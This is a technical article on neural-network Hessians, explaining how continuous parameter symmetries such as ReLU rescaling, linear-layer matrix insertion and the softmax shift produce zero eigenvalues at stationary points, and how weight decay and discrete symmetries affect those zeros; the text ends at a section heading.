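# Zero eigenvalues of neural-network Hessians caused by continuous symmetries

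## The Hessian, stationary points and continuous symmetries

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's loss with respect to its parameters. It describes how the loss curves around a particular setting of those parameters, and researchers use it to study training, generalisation and which weights they can prune. In trained networks, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues lie close to zero, partly because many networks have continuous symmetries, meaning that their parameters can change smoothly without affecting the loss. Wherever the gradient vanishes, each independent direction of such change gives the Hessian an eigenvalue of exactly zero.

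### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network computes an output f(θ, x) from an input x and a list θ of d adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the signals passing between layers. The rest are biases, constants added to those signals. Training uses n examples, each an input paired with the right answer. A function ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the right answer on one example, and the loss L(θ) is the average of ℓ over all n examples. Once the examples are fixed, L depends only on θ, so one can picture it as a landscape with d horizontal directions and the loss as height.

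The gradient is the list of the d first derivatives of the loss L. A stationary point (or critical point) is a setting of the parameters at which all of these derivatives are zero, so small changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged to first order. It can be a minimum, a saddle (where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others) or a maximum, though maxima matter little here.

To tell these apart one needs the Hessian H, the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. Near a stationary point θ*, a small step v changes the loss by approximately

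L(θ* + v) − L(θ*) ≈ ½ vᵀHv.

An eigenvector of H is a direction v that the matrix only rescales, Hv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Moving a small distance t along an eigenvector from a stationary point changes the loss by about ½λt², so the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. H is symmetric, so it has d real eigenvalues with mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. The stationary point is a minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive and a saddle if some are positive and some negative. A direction with eigenvalue zero is a null direction, and the null directions together form the kernel of H.

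The smallest network that shows all of this has one input, one hidden unit with no activation function, and one output, so that f = abx with two weights a and b. For a single training example with input x = 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradient vanishes at a = b = 0 and everywhere on the curve ab = 1. At the origin the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle point. At the point a = 2, b = ½ on the curve, the eigenvalues are 4.25 and 0, and the null direction (2, −½) is tangent to the curve.

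This little network has two parameters where one number, the product ab, would do. Larger networks are over-parameterised in the same way: many settings of θ give the same function. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, analyse a two-layer linear network with N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs. It has N² + NC weights, but all it can compute is multiplication by a single C × N matrix. With N = 20 and C = 3, that makes 460 weights to specify 60 numbers. (People also use "over-parameterised" for a network with more parameters than it needs to fit its n training examples. The two often go together, but the surplus in the linear network has nothing to do with how much data there is.)

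### Continuous symmetries

A continuous symmetry is a smoothly adjustable change of the parameters that leaves the loss the same. In symbols, it is a map φ(α, θ), with α a real number that works like a dial, such that φ(0, θ) = θ and

L(φ(α, θ)) = L(θ) for every α and every θ.

The generator φ' of φ is the derivative of φ with respect to α at α = 0. It is a vector with d entries that gives the parameters' initial velocity as α increases from 0. Yang and Ziyin (2025) call essentially the same thing the "characteristic direction" in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*. The orbit of θ is the set of all parameter settings reachable from θ by applying the symmetries.

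In the two-weight network the symmetry is φ = (eᵅa, e⁻ᵅb), which keeps the product ab fixed. The generator is (a, −b). At a = 2, b = ½ this is (2, −½), the null direction above, and the orbit is the branch of the curve ab = 1 that passes through the point. At the origin, the whole family of transformations belongs to the stabiliser, the set of symmetries that leave the point fixed. The generator there is the zero vector, and the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue. A symmetry of the loss therefore produces a null direction only at the stationary points it moves.

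Real networks have symmetries of the same kind, and three of them recur throughout the literature. The first is the rescaling of a hidden unit with the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit computes max(0, w·x + b) from its incoming weights w and bias b, then passes the result on through outgoing weights u. Multiplying w and b by a positive number c multiplies the unit's output by c, and dividing u by c cancels this change, so the next layer receives the same input. With c = eᵅ, the generator has the entries w, b and −u at this unit and zeros everywhere else. The factor c has to be positive because changing the sign of a ReLU's input does not simply change the sign of its output. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) derives the same symmetry, for any dataset, for every hidden unit whose activation scales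 in this way, including leaky ReLU.

Two linear layers in a row allow much more. If W₁ and W₂ are their weight matrices, with h hidden units between them, then for any invertible h × h matrix M

W₂W₁x = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x.

Replacing W₁ by MW₁ and W₂ by W₂M⁻¹ therefore changes the weights but not the output. Setting M = e^(αA), where A is an arbitrary h × h matrix, gives a continuous family of such changes with generator (AW₁, −W₂A). Kühn and Rosenow classify the choices of A by their effect on the hidden units. A diagonal A rescales the units one by one, as in the ReLU case, and an antisymmetric A rotates them into one another. A symmetric A with zero diagonal gives what they call a hyperbolic rotation. With a ReLU between the two layers, in general only the rescalings, of these continuous families, remain exact symmetries.

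Purely linear networks are used mostly in theoretical work, but matrices that enter a network only through their product are common. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) find this symmetry in the query and key matrices of transformer attention and in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large model by adding a product of two thin matrices to its weights.

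The remaining case is the softmax output of a classifier. The last layer produces C numbers z₁, …, z_C, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). Adding the same number s to every z multiplies the numerator and the denominator by eˢ, so the probabilities don't change. Adding α to all C biases of the last layer produces such a shift. So does adding α to all C entries in one column of its weight matrix, since a column holds the weights from one hidden unit to every output. The generator has ones in those C places and zeros elsewhere. It is the same vector at every θ, so the orbit is a straight line.

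Rescaling and matrix insertion leave the network's output unchanged for every input. The softmax shift changes the raw outputs z but not the probabilities, and hence not the loss. Zhao and colleagues give another example, in which a self-supervised loss depends only on inner products between the outputs of a linear network, so rotating all the outputs together changes them but not the loss. The definition above covers all of these cases because it requires only that L be constant.

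Swapping the incoming and outgoing weights of two hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged, whatever the activation. Unlike a continuous symmetry, the swap jumps from one setting of the weights to another, usually a distant one, with no intermediate steps. It therefore has no generator and, as Kühn and Rosenow point out, produces no zero eigenvalues. A layer of h distinct units has h! equivalent arrangements, and every minimum reappears at each of them. Yang and Ziyin show that a discrete symmetry still constrains the Hessian at the settings it leaves unchanged, for instance where the two units are identical, but this constrains the pattern of the matrix and doesn't by itself make any curvature vanish.

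### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the residual

The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs, and applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian accordingly, H = G + R, with

G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀSᵢJᵢ and R = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c (∂ℓᵢ/∂f_c) ∇²f_c(θ, xᵢ).

Here Jᵢ is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters on example i, and Sᵢ holds the second derivatives of the score ℓ with respect to the outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix G has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, which are convex in the outputs. The residual term R contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the parameters, each weighted by the derivative of ℓ with respect to that output.

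In the two-weight network, G has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and R has zeros on the diagonal and ab − 1 off it. On the curve ab = 1 the residual is zero, so H = G. At the origin G is zero, so the saddle there comes entirely from R.

With squared loss, the weight ∂ℓ/∂f is the error, output minus answer, so R is zero when the network fits every training example exactly. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which studies movement along flat directions, measures the loss against the trained network's own outputs, so every error is zero at the starting point and G can be used in place of H. R is also zero if the outputs are linear in the parameters. According to *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024), G approximates the Hessian well for very wide networks because their outputs are close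 to linear in the parameters during training.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, reaches zero only when the network assigns probability 1 to the correct class, which would take infinitely large outputs. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) describes a VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on the CIFAR-10 image set to 100% accuracy and a loss of about 0.001. Its Hessian still had an eigenvalue of −0.004 or lower. G cannot have a negative eigenvalue, so the residual must account for it. For the expected loss over the whole data distribution, H also equals G if the network's probabilities match the true ones for every input, because the errors then average out to zero even though individual errors are not zero. Arjevani (2026) uses this identity in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* for networks that classify points drawn from Gaussian clusters.

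### Zero, small and flat

The claims "this eigenvalue is zero", "this eigenvalue is tiny" and "the loss doesn't change in this direction" are different but easy to confuse.

A null direction of the Hessian need not be flat. A direction is flat only if it is tangent to a curve of parameters along which the loss stays constant. The function x² + y⁴ has its minimum at the origin, where its second derivative is 2 in the x direction and exactly 0 in the y direction, so y is a null direction. But a step of 0.1 along y raises the function by 0.0001, a step of 1 raises it by 1, and there is no curve through the origin along which the function stays constant. The function x² has the same Hessian at the origin and is constant along y, so the Hessian at that point cannot distinguish the two cases.

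Telling the two functions apart takes more than second derivatives. One option is to compare the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume scales as ε^½ for x² on a bounded patch and as ε^¾ for x² + y⁴. The exponent is called the learning coefficient in singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies models whose parameters the data do not uniquely determine. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain that it equals half the rank of the Hessian (the number of non-zero eigenvalues) when the loss is locally a sum of quadratic terms, but can differ when some direction is quartic. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) reports a point in reduced-rank regression, where the model is a product of two matrices,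 at which the rank is less than twice the coefficient because terms above second order contribute.

An eigenvalue can be small without being zero. Bushnaq and colleagues use the one-parameter loss c²w² + w⁴ with c much smaller than 1. Its second derivative at zero is 2c², which is 0.0002 for c = 0.01, so the loss is approximately a parabola close enough to the minimum. But once w exceeds 0.01 the quartic term is larger, and probing the loss with bigger steps would make the direction look like a null one. One can check this by fitting the growth of the loss along a direction to a power of the step size, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does in a language model. A power of 2 means ordinary curvature, and a higher power means that the quadratic term is either zero or negligible at the scale of the steps.

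A flat direction also need not be a null direction of the Hessian. Arjevani gives the example x² − y², which is zero along the line x = y because the positive and negative curvatures cancel there. Its Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so it has no null directions. At a minimum the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so every flat direction is null. At a saddle, showing that a flat direction is null requires a further argument. For directions generated by a continuous symmetry, the argument is that the symmetry maps stationary points to stationary points.

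Training rarely ends at an exact stationary point. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), an early study of these spectra, found that the gradient was still not zero when training stopped. An eigenvalue that symmetry would make exactly zero at a stationary point may then be small rather than zero, making it hard to distinguish from one that is small for another reason.

A small image classifier that Kühn and Rosenow train on CIFAR-10 has 410,880 parameters, so its Hessian has 410,880 eigenvalues. The Hessians of such networks have many thousands of eigenvalues near zero, and the networks' symmetries make some of these exactly zero wherever the gradient is zero.

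## Why a continuous symmetry gives a null direction at a stationary point

The proof needs only the chain rule and the product rule, but it requires the gradient to be zero. This condition may not hold exactly after training, because training usually stops a little short of a stationary point, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shifts the point it approaches.

### The derivation

By definition, a continuous symmetry satisfies L(φ(α, θ)) = L(θ) for every α and every θ. The right-hand side doesn't depend on α, so the left-hand side has derivative zero with respect to α. At α = 0, where φ(0, θ) = θ, the chain rule turns this into

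∇L(θ) · φ'(θ) = 0.

Call this the gradient identity. At every θ, stationary or not, the gradient is perpendicular to the generator. Because the identity holds everywhere, one can differentiate it again, this time with respect to a parameter θⱼ. The left-hand side is a sum of products (∂L/∂θᵢ)φ'ᵢ, so the product rule gives

Σᵢ (∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θᵢ) φ'ᵢ + Σᵢ (∂φ'ᵢ/∂θⱼ)(∂L/∂θᵢ) = 0.

The first sum is the j-th entry of Hφ'. Let ∂φ' be the d × d matrix with ∂φ'ᵢ/∂θⱼ in row i and column j. The d equations, one for each j, then combine into the Hessian identity,

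Hφ' + (∂φ')ᵀ∇L = 0.

At a stationary point ∇L = 0, so the second term disappears and Hφ' = 0. If φ' is nonzero there, it is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero.

In the two-weight network, with L = ½(ab − 1)² and generator φ' = (a, −b), the gradient is (ab − 1)(b, a), and its product with the generator is (ab − 1)(ab − ab) = 0. The Hessian H has rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²), so Hφ' = (1 − ab)(b, −a). The matrix ∂φ' is diagonal with entries 1 and −1, so (∂φ')ᵀ∇L = (ab − 1)(b, −a). Therefore Hφ' + (∂φ')ᵀ∇L = 0 for every a and b. On the curve ab = 1, both terms are zero. At a = 2, b = ½, for example, the Hessian has rows (¼, 1) and (1, 4), and its product with the generator (2, −½) is (0, 0). At the origin the generator is zero, so the identity reduces to 0 = 0 and does not constrain the Hessian.

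A second proof, which covers saddles as well as minima, shows that the gradient stays zero along the orbit near a stationary point θ*. Differentiating L(φ(α, θ)) = L(θ) with respect to θ gives Jᵀ∇L(φ(α, θ)) = ∇L(θ), where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to θ. J is the identity matrix at α = 0, so it is invertible for small α, and the gradient at φ(α, θ*) must be zero because the gradient at θ* is. Its derivative with respect to α is therefore also zero, and at α = 0 that derivative is Hφ'. By contrast, x² − y² is constant along the line x = y, but that line isn't a null direction at the origin because the gradient is nonzero everywhere else on it. Zhao, Ganev and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*, prove for groups of symmetries that if one point of an orbit is stationary, so is every other. Arjevani uses the same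 reasoning to show that any direction tangent to a curve of stationary points lies in the kernel, whether or not the curve comes from a symmetry.

The derivation assumes that L has second derivatives near θ, that φ has a derivative with respect to α at α = 0, and that the generator φ' has a derivative with respect to θ. The transformations need not be linear in the parameters or form a group; Yang and Ziyin also point out that smoothness is enough. Because the ReLU has a kink at zero, the training loss of a ReLU network can lack second derivatives at parameter settings where some hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero on some training example. Elsewhere, a small enough change of the parameters switches no unit on or off for any training example, and the loss is smooth as long as ℓ is. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central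 Flow Analysis*, restrict their calculation for a two-layer ReLU network to a region where no unit switches. Rescaling a unit by a positive factor never changes the sign of its input, so a rescaling orbit that starts inside such a region stays inside it.

### Away from a stationary point

At a = 1, b = 2 the product is 2 and the gradient is (2, 1). The Hessian has rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), and it sends the generator (1, −2) to (−2, 1), in agreement with the Hessian identity. Its eigenvalues are about 5.85 and −0.85, so neither is zero, although the loss is constant along the hyperbola ab = 2 through this point.

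The Hessian measures curvature along straight lines, and the orbit is curved. A straight step of size t along the generator leads to (1 + t, 2 − 2t), where the product is 2 − 2t². That is closer to the target of 1, so the loss falls, by about 2t². The step has left the hyperbola, and since the gradient isn't zero, leaving it changes the loss. Differentiating the loss twice along the orbit, as Kunin and colleagues and Arjevani both do, gives the exact relation

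φ'ᵀHφ' = −∇L · φ'',

where φ'' is the second derivative of φ with respect to α at α = 0, the acceleration along the orbit. Here φ'' = (1, 2), so both sides equal −4.

Kühn and Rosenow illustrate rotational symmetry with the "Mexican hat" of physics, a surface with a bump in the middle and a circular valley around it. Take L = ¼(r² − 1)² in two dimensions, where r is the distance from the origin. The generator of rotations is φ' = (−y, x), which points around the circle, and the Hessian identity gives Hφ' = (r² − 1)φ'. So φ' is an eigenvector everywhere except the origin, where it vanishes. Its eigenvalue is negative for r < 1, positive for r > 1, and zero only at the bottom of the valley, where r = 1.

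The Hessian identity also limits how far from zero an eigenvalue can drift when training stops early. For the rescaling of a ReLU unit, ∂φ' is diagonal, with 1 for the incoming weights and bias, −1 for the outgoing weights and 0 for everything else. Kunin and colleagues write the result as

H(θ₁ − θ₂) + g₁ − g₂ = 0,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the incoming and outgoing parameters, padded with zeros, and g₁ and g₂ are the matching parts of the gradient. So Hφ' is exactly as long as the part of the gradient that belongs to this unit. A symmetric matrix always has an eigenvalue whose absolute value is at most ‖Hv‖/‖v‖, for any non-zero vector v. Hence a unit whose weights have length 1 and whose gradient has length 0.001 guarantees an eigenvalue between −0.001 and 0.001.

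In the two-weight network, changing the weights from (2, 0.5) to (2, 0.51) raises their product from 1 to 1.02. The bound is then 0.02, and the eigenvalue that was zero becomes about −0.01. It is negative because the product is above its target, and it would be positive if the product were slightly below. We should therefore expect an exact symmetry to give small eigenvalues of either sign in a network that has almost finished training.

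### How sharpness changes along an orbit

Every point on the curve ab = 1 gives the same function, f = x. The Hessian at each point has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The second eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Researchers call the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian the sharpness, and many have linked low sharpness to good generalisation. In this network, moving along the curve can make the sharpness arbitrarily large without changing the outputs.

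Differentiating L(φ(α, θ)) = L(θ) twice with respect to θ shows what stays the same. At a stationary point θ*,

H(θ*) = Jᵀ H(φ(α, θ*)) J,

with J again the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to θ. As long as J is invertible, two matrices related in this way have the same numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues themselves agree if J is a rotation, but in general they differ. In the two-weight network J is diagonal with entries eᵅ and e⁻ᵅ, which stretches one axis and squeezes the other.

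Batch normalisation, a common layer that subtracts the mean from a unit's input and divides by its standard deviation over a batch of examples, gives a clear example. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights w and bias b by c > 0 does not change the network's output, because the normalisation removes the factor, as Kunin and colleagues explain. It does divide the block of the Hessian for these parameters by c², so making the weights and bias ten times larger makes the curvature in that block a hundred times smaller.

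Anyone claiming that flat minima generalise better has to specify which point on the orbit they mean, or use a measure of flatness that is constant along orbits. The number of zero eigenvalues is constant along orbits, but the sharpness is not, except under symmetries that rotate the parameters.

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the parameters move at velocity −∇L. By the gradient identity, this velocity is perpendicular to the generator. For the two-weight network, this means that a² − b² never changes, so the initial weights determine where on the orbit training ends. They also determine the sharpness there, which is √((a² − b²)² + 4) on the curve ab = 1. Starting from a = 1, b = 0, gradient flow ends at a point with sharpness √5, about 2.2. Starting from a = 3, b = 0, it ends at the same function with sharpness √85, about 9.2.

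Gradient descent takes finite steps, so it need not conserve a² − b² as gradient flow does. With learning rate η it cannot settle at a minimum where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, because each step along the sharpest direction would overshoot by more than the last. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4, which excludes the point (2, ½). Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis study the regime near this limit, known as the edge of stability, in which the weights oscillate across the valley while drifting along it. They follow the average path and find that the oscillation pushes a² − b² towards zero, which lowers the sharpness, but that it generally stops before a² − b² reaches zero. In their runs from three random starting points, gradient flow preserved a² − b² up to numerical error, while gradient descent changed it by an amount comparable to its initial size. A network's sharpness after training therefore depends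 on the initial weights and the learning rate as well as on the function it has learned.

### Zeros that do not need a stationary point

The condition ∇L = 0 is stronger than some cases require. Moving along the generator of a ReLU rescaling, or of a matrix insertion between linear layers, changes no output to first order, so Jᵢφ' = 0 for every training example i, where Jᵢ holds the first derivatives of the outputs on that example. Every term JᵢᵀSᵢJᵢ of the Gauss–Newton matrix G ends in Jᵢ, and therefore

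Gφ' = 0 at every θ.

Kühn and Rosenow make this point for their linear networks. At (1, 2) in the two-weight network, G has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) and sends (1, −2) to (0, 0). H does not, because the residual term R sends (1, −2) to (−2, 1).

They also point out that, for squared loss and softmax cross-entropy, G is the Hessian of the loss with the network's current outputs as targets. The network is at a minimum of that loss throughout training, so one can use G to check a symmetry numerically on a half-trained network, where the eigenvalues of H may be far from zero.

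The softmax shift changes all C raw outputs z by the same amount, so Jᵢφ' is a nonzero vector with C equal entries. But the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to z is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p holds the C probabilities. This matrix sends any vector of equal entries to zero because the probabilities sum to 1, so Gφ' = 0 here too.

For the softmax shift, H has the same property. The generator is the same vector v at every θ, so ∂φ' = 0 and the correction term in the Hessian identity vanishes whatever the gradient is:

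Hv = 0 at every θ.

Consider a two-class classifier whose only parameters are the biases b₁ and b₂, and suppose that the correct answer is always class 1. Its loss, log(1 + e^(b₂ − b₁)), doesn't change when the same constant is added to both biases. Kunin and colleagues call this a translation symmetry. Its orbits are straight lines, so the straight-line curvature that the Hessian measures is also the curvature along the orbit, which is zero. The Hessian is p₁p₂ times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the predicted class probabilities. It sends (1, 1) to zero everywhere, although the loss has no stationary point because it keeps falling as b₁ − b₂ grows. At b₁ = b₂ = 0, for example, the gradient is (−½, ½) and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and ½. Larger two-class networks have the same symmetry. Arjevani notes that their cross-entropy loss depends on the final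 layer only through the difference between its two rows, so adding the same vector to both rows leaves the loss unchanged.

### What weight decay does to the zeros

In practice, training often minimises L plus a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖², called weight decay or L2 regularisation, where μ is a small positive number. The penalty depends on the size of the weights, so most symmetries of L change the total.

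For the two-weight network, the total loss is ½(ab − 1)² + (μ/2)(a² + b²). If 0 < μ < 1, it has two minima, at a = b = √(1 − μ) and a = b = −√(1 − μ), instead of a curve of minima. At both, the Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 1 − 2μ off it. Its eigenvalues are 2 − 2μ in the direction (1, 1) and 2μ in the generator's direction, (1, −1). The second eigenvalue is zero when μ = 0 and 0.02 when μ = 0.01. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, work out the same example for an arbitrary target. They follow physics in calling the generator's direction a pseudo-Goldstone mode, meaning a direction that an exact symmetry would make flat but that has some curvature because something breaks the symmetry.

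Half of the 2μ comes directly from the second derivative of the penalty, and the other half from the residual term. The penalty holds the product ab at 1 − μ, slightly below its target, and the remaining error of −μ gives the data loss a curvature of μ along (1, −1). The Gauss–Newton matrix of the data loss still sends (1, −1) to zero, because moving in that direction doesn't change the network's function to first order. Ersoy and colleagues use this to distinguish the positive curvature along (1, 1), which reflects what the network has learned from the data, from that along (1, −1), which carries no information about the data.

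At a stationary point of the penalised loss, ∇L = −μθ, so the gradient identity becomes θ · φ' = 0. For a ReLU unit, this means that the squared length of its incoming weights and bias equals the squared length of its outgoing weights. With weight decay, therefore, only the balanced points of each orbit can be stationary. For a batch-normalised unit, the generator consists of the incoming weights and bias themselves, so the condition would require their squared length to be zero. No stationary point with non-zero weights exists in that case, because shrinking the weights and bias always lowers the penalty without changing L.

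The Hessian identity becomes Hφ' = μ(∂φ')ᵀθ. Many symmetries are linear in the parameters, so φ' = Tθ for a fixed matrix T. The identity is then Hφ' = μTᵀθ. For rescalings, T is symmetric, so Hφ' = μφ'. The penalty adds another μ, which gives an eigenvalue of 2μ. For rotations of the hidden units between two linear layers, T is antisymmetric, so Hφ' = −μφ'. The penalty cancels this exactly, because rotating the weights doesn't change their norm and is therefore still an exact symmetry of the penalised loss. For the softmax shift, Hφ' = 0 everywhere, so the eigenvalue is μ, which comes entirely from the penalty. Assuming that the penalty covers every parameter and that the generator isn't zero, the eigenvalues at a stationary point of the penalised loss are as follows.

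| Symmetry of the data loss L | Hessian of L plus the penalty | Hessian of L alone, same point |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of a ReLU unit | 2μ | μ |
| Rotation between two linear layers | 0 | −μ |
| Softmax shift | μ | 0 |

These values are exact and don't depend on the data or the rest of the network, but they do depend on which loss one differentiates. After training with weight decay, the Hessian of the data loss alone has slightly positive eigenvalues along rescaling directions and slightly negative ones along rotation directions, even at perfect convergence. With μ = 10⁻⁴, the strength in one of the VGG-16 runs of Kunin and colleagues, a rescaling direction at such a point would have eigenvalue 0.0001 for the data loss and 0.0002 for the loss with weight decay. On most plots of a spectrum, neither value could be distinguished from zero.

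An eigenvalue that is small but not zero can slow training. Bamler and Mandt (2018), in *Improving Optimization for Models With Continuous Symmetry Breaking*, show that an exact symmetry is harmless for gradient descent, since all points along the orbit are equally good. If a small extra term favours one point, the orbit becomes a shallow valley with a single lowest point, and gradient descent moves slowly along it. Their main example is a model that learns one set of word or item vectors for each of T time steps, with a term of strength λ pulling neighbouring steps together. Rotating all the vectors of one time step leaves that step's own loss unchanged, but the coupling term penalises rotations that vary over time. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue in the directions that would otherwise be flat is 2λ(1 − cos(π/T)), or about 0.011λ for the 30 time steps of their toy experiment. Rotating all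 time steps together remains an exact symmetry, so its eigenvalues stay zero. They built an optimiser that treats the symmetry directions separately, and it converged orders of magnitude faster than plain gradient descent.

### Why discrete symmetries do not force zeros

A permutation of hidden units or a flip of signs has no dial α, so the first step of the derivation, differentiating with respect to α, is impossible. What remains is differentiation with respect to θ. Suppose that L(Pθ) = L(θ) for a fixed matrix P. Differentiating twice gives PᵀH(Pθ)P = H(θ), which relates the Hessians at two different points. At a setting that P leaves where it is, Pθ = θ, the two points coincide and

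PᵀHP = H.

Permutations and reflections are orthogonal matrices, so this is the same as HP = PH. In words, the Hessian commutes with the transformation.

Swapping a and b doesn't change the loss ½(ab − 1)². At a point that the swap moves, such as (2, ½), this symmetry only relates the Hessian to the one at (½, 2). At points with a = b, which the swap leaves fixed, the Hessian must commute with the swap. This forces the eigenvectors to be (1, 1) and (1, −1) but doesn't determine their eigenvalues. Weight decay breaks the rescaling symmetry but preserves the swap, so it tests whether the swap alone forces a zero eigenvalue. At a = b = √(1 − μ), the eigenvectors are still (1, 1) and (1, −1), and neither eigenvalue is zero. The sign flip (a, b) → (−a, −b) also remains a symmetry under weight decay. It exchanges the two minima, as Ersoy and colleagues point out, and doesn't constrain the Hessian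 at either.

Suppose that two hidden units in a larger network have identical weights, so that swapping them changes nothing. Yang and Ziyin's results for mirror symmetries then apply, with the swap as the reflection. The gradient has no component along directions that make the two units differ, and the Hessian doesn't mix these directions with those that keep the units identical. Full-batch gradient descent will therefore never separate them. But the curvature along the directions that separate them can be positive, negative or zero, depending on the data.

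Bigger groups of permutations can make eigenvalues equal. Arjevani's example is the sum of all products vᵢvⱼ with i < j, a polynomial in n variables that doesn't change when they are reordered. Its Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else, so its eigenvalues are n − 1, once, and −1, repeated n − 1 times. The symmetry forces this repetition but doesn't make the repeated value zero. When a repeated eigenvalue is zero, the symmetry explains why it is repeated, and something else has to explain why it is zero.

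### Who stated the identity

The idea that continuous symmetries produce flat directions came into machine learning partly from physics, where it is called Goldstone's theorem. Bamler and Mandt (2018) state it for minima. They observe that a rotationally symmetric loss has a continuous family of minima and that the gradient is zero on all of them, so the Hessian must have a zero eigenvalue for every direction tangent to the family. They use this only to explain slow convergence and don't describe what happens away from a minimum.

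Kunin and colleagues gave the general identity in 2020. They treat L(φ(α, θ)) as a function of both θ and α and compute all its second derivatives. The mixed derivative in θ and α gives the Hessian identity, and the second derivative in α gives the relation for φ'ᵀHφ'. They then write out the result for translation, scaling and rescaling symmetries. In a table, they credit earlier authors for particular gradient and Hessian properties but cite nobody for the mixed-derivative one. They mainly study how symmetry affects the path of training, and they use the Hessian result very little.

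Zhao, Ganev and colleagues searched in 2022 for more symmetries, including ones that depend on the data and act non-linearly on the weights. They prove the gradient identity for groups of matrices and the result about stationary orbits. The null direction follows by differentiating along the orbit, as in the second proof above.

Yang and Ziyin, in December 2025, extend the identities from symmetry to equivariance, where transforming the parameters transforms the network's output in a known way instead of leaving it alone. They credit Kunin and colleagues with an equivalent second-order result for continuous symmetries. Under equivariance the right-hand side of each identity is no longer zero, and one obtains a formula for the curvature in place of a null direction. A ReLU network with m layers and no biases, for example, multiplies its output by cᵐ when one multiplies all of its weights by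 c > 0. For a single output y and a single example, the curvature along the weight vector θ satisfies

θᵀHθ = m²y² ℓ''(y) + m(m − 1)y ℓ'(y).

In the two-weight network, m = 2. On the curve ab = 1, the output is y = 1, with ℓ' = 0 and ℓ'' = 1, so θᵀHθ = 4 at every point. Dividing by ‖θ‖² gives a lower bound on the sharpness. At (2, ½) the bound is 4/4.25, or about 0.94, while the sharpness is 4.25. At the balanced point (1, 1), both are 2.

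## How many zero eigenvalues the symmetries guarantee

The number of zero eigenvalues that symmetries guarantee at a stationary point depends heavily on the architecture. It is 400 out of 460 eigenvalues for a small linear network, 384 out of 410,880 for a ReLU image classifier, and about 1.18 million out of 124 million for a small transformer.

### The counting rule

At a stationary point, the Hessian maps every generator to zero, so its kernel contains the whole space that the generators span. The dimension of that space is the guaranteed number of zero eigenvalues. This number equals the number of generators if they are linearly independent, which can be true at one parameter setting and false at another.

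In three dimensions, the Mexican-hat loss is again ¼(r² − 1)², where r is the distance from the origin. Its minima form a sphere, and its symmetries have three generators, for rotations about the x, y and z axes. Rotating about the z axis leaves the minimum (0, 0, 1) fixed, so that generator is the zero vector there. The other two are (0, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so the rule guarantees two zeros, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2, 0 and 0. At the minimum (0.6, 0, 0.8), all three generators are non-zero, but those for the x and z axes, (0, −0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0), lie along the same line, so the count is again two.

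When the symmetries form a smooth group, there is a shortcut. Arjevani states it for any stationary point θ: the orbit directions span a subspace of the kernel with dimension

dim(group) − dim(stabiliser of θ).

The dimension of a group is the number of independent parameters needed to describe its elements. The group of rotations in three dimensions has dimension three. At any point on the sphere, the stabiliser consists of the rotations about the axis through that point and has dimension one, so the rule guarantees two zero eigenvalues. At the origin the stabiliser is the whole group, so the rule guarantees none, and all three eigenvalues of the Hessian there are −1.

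Yang and Ziyin give the same rule with a slip. They suppose that a model has q independent symmetries whose directions span a q-dimensional subspace, and conclude that the Hessian has "at least p zero eigenvalues", where p is the number of parameters of the transformation. Their argument gives q instead. On the sphere, p is 3 and q is 2, and the Hessian has only two zero eigenvalues.

The rule gives only a lower bound, because some null directions have nothing to do with symmetry and others are transverse flat directions, which no symmetry of the whole loss generates. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) study a closely related quantity, the number of independent ways a network's function can change when its parameters move slightly. Symmetries keep this quantity below the number of parameters. But it also varies across parameter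 settings of the same architecture, and the paper gives examples of settings that compute the same function although no symmetry connects them. In such networks, counting symmetries cannot give the full dimension of the kernel.

### Two linear layers

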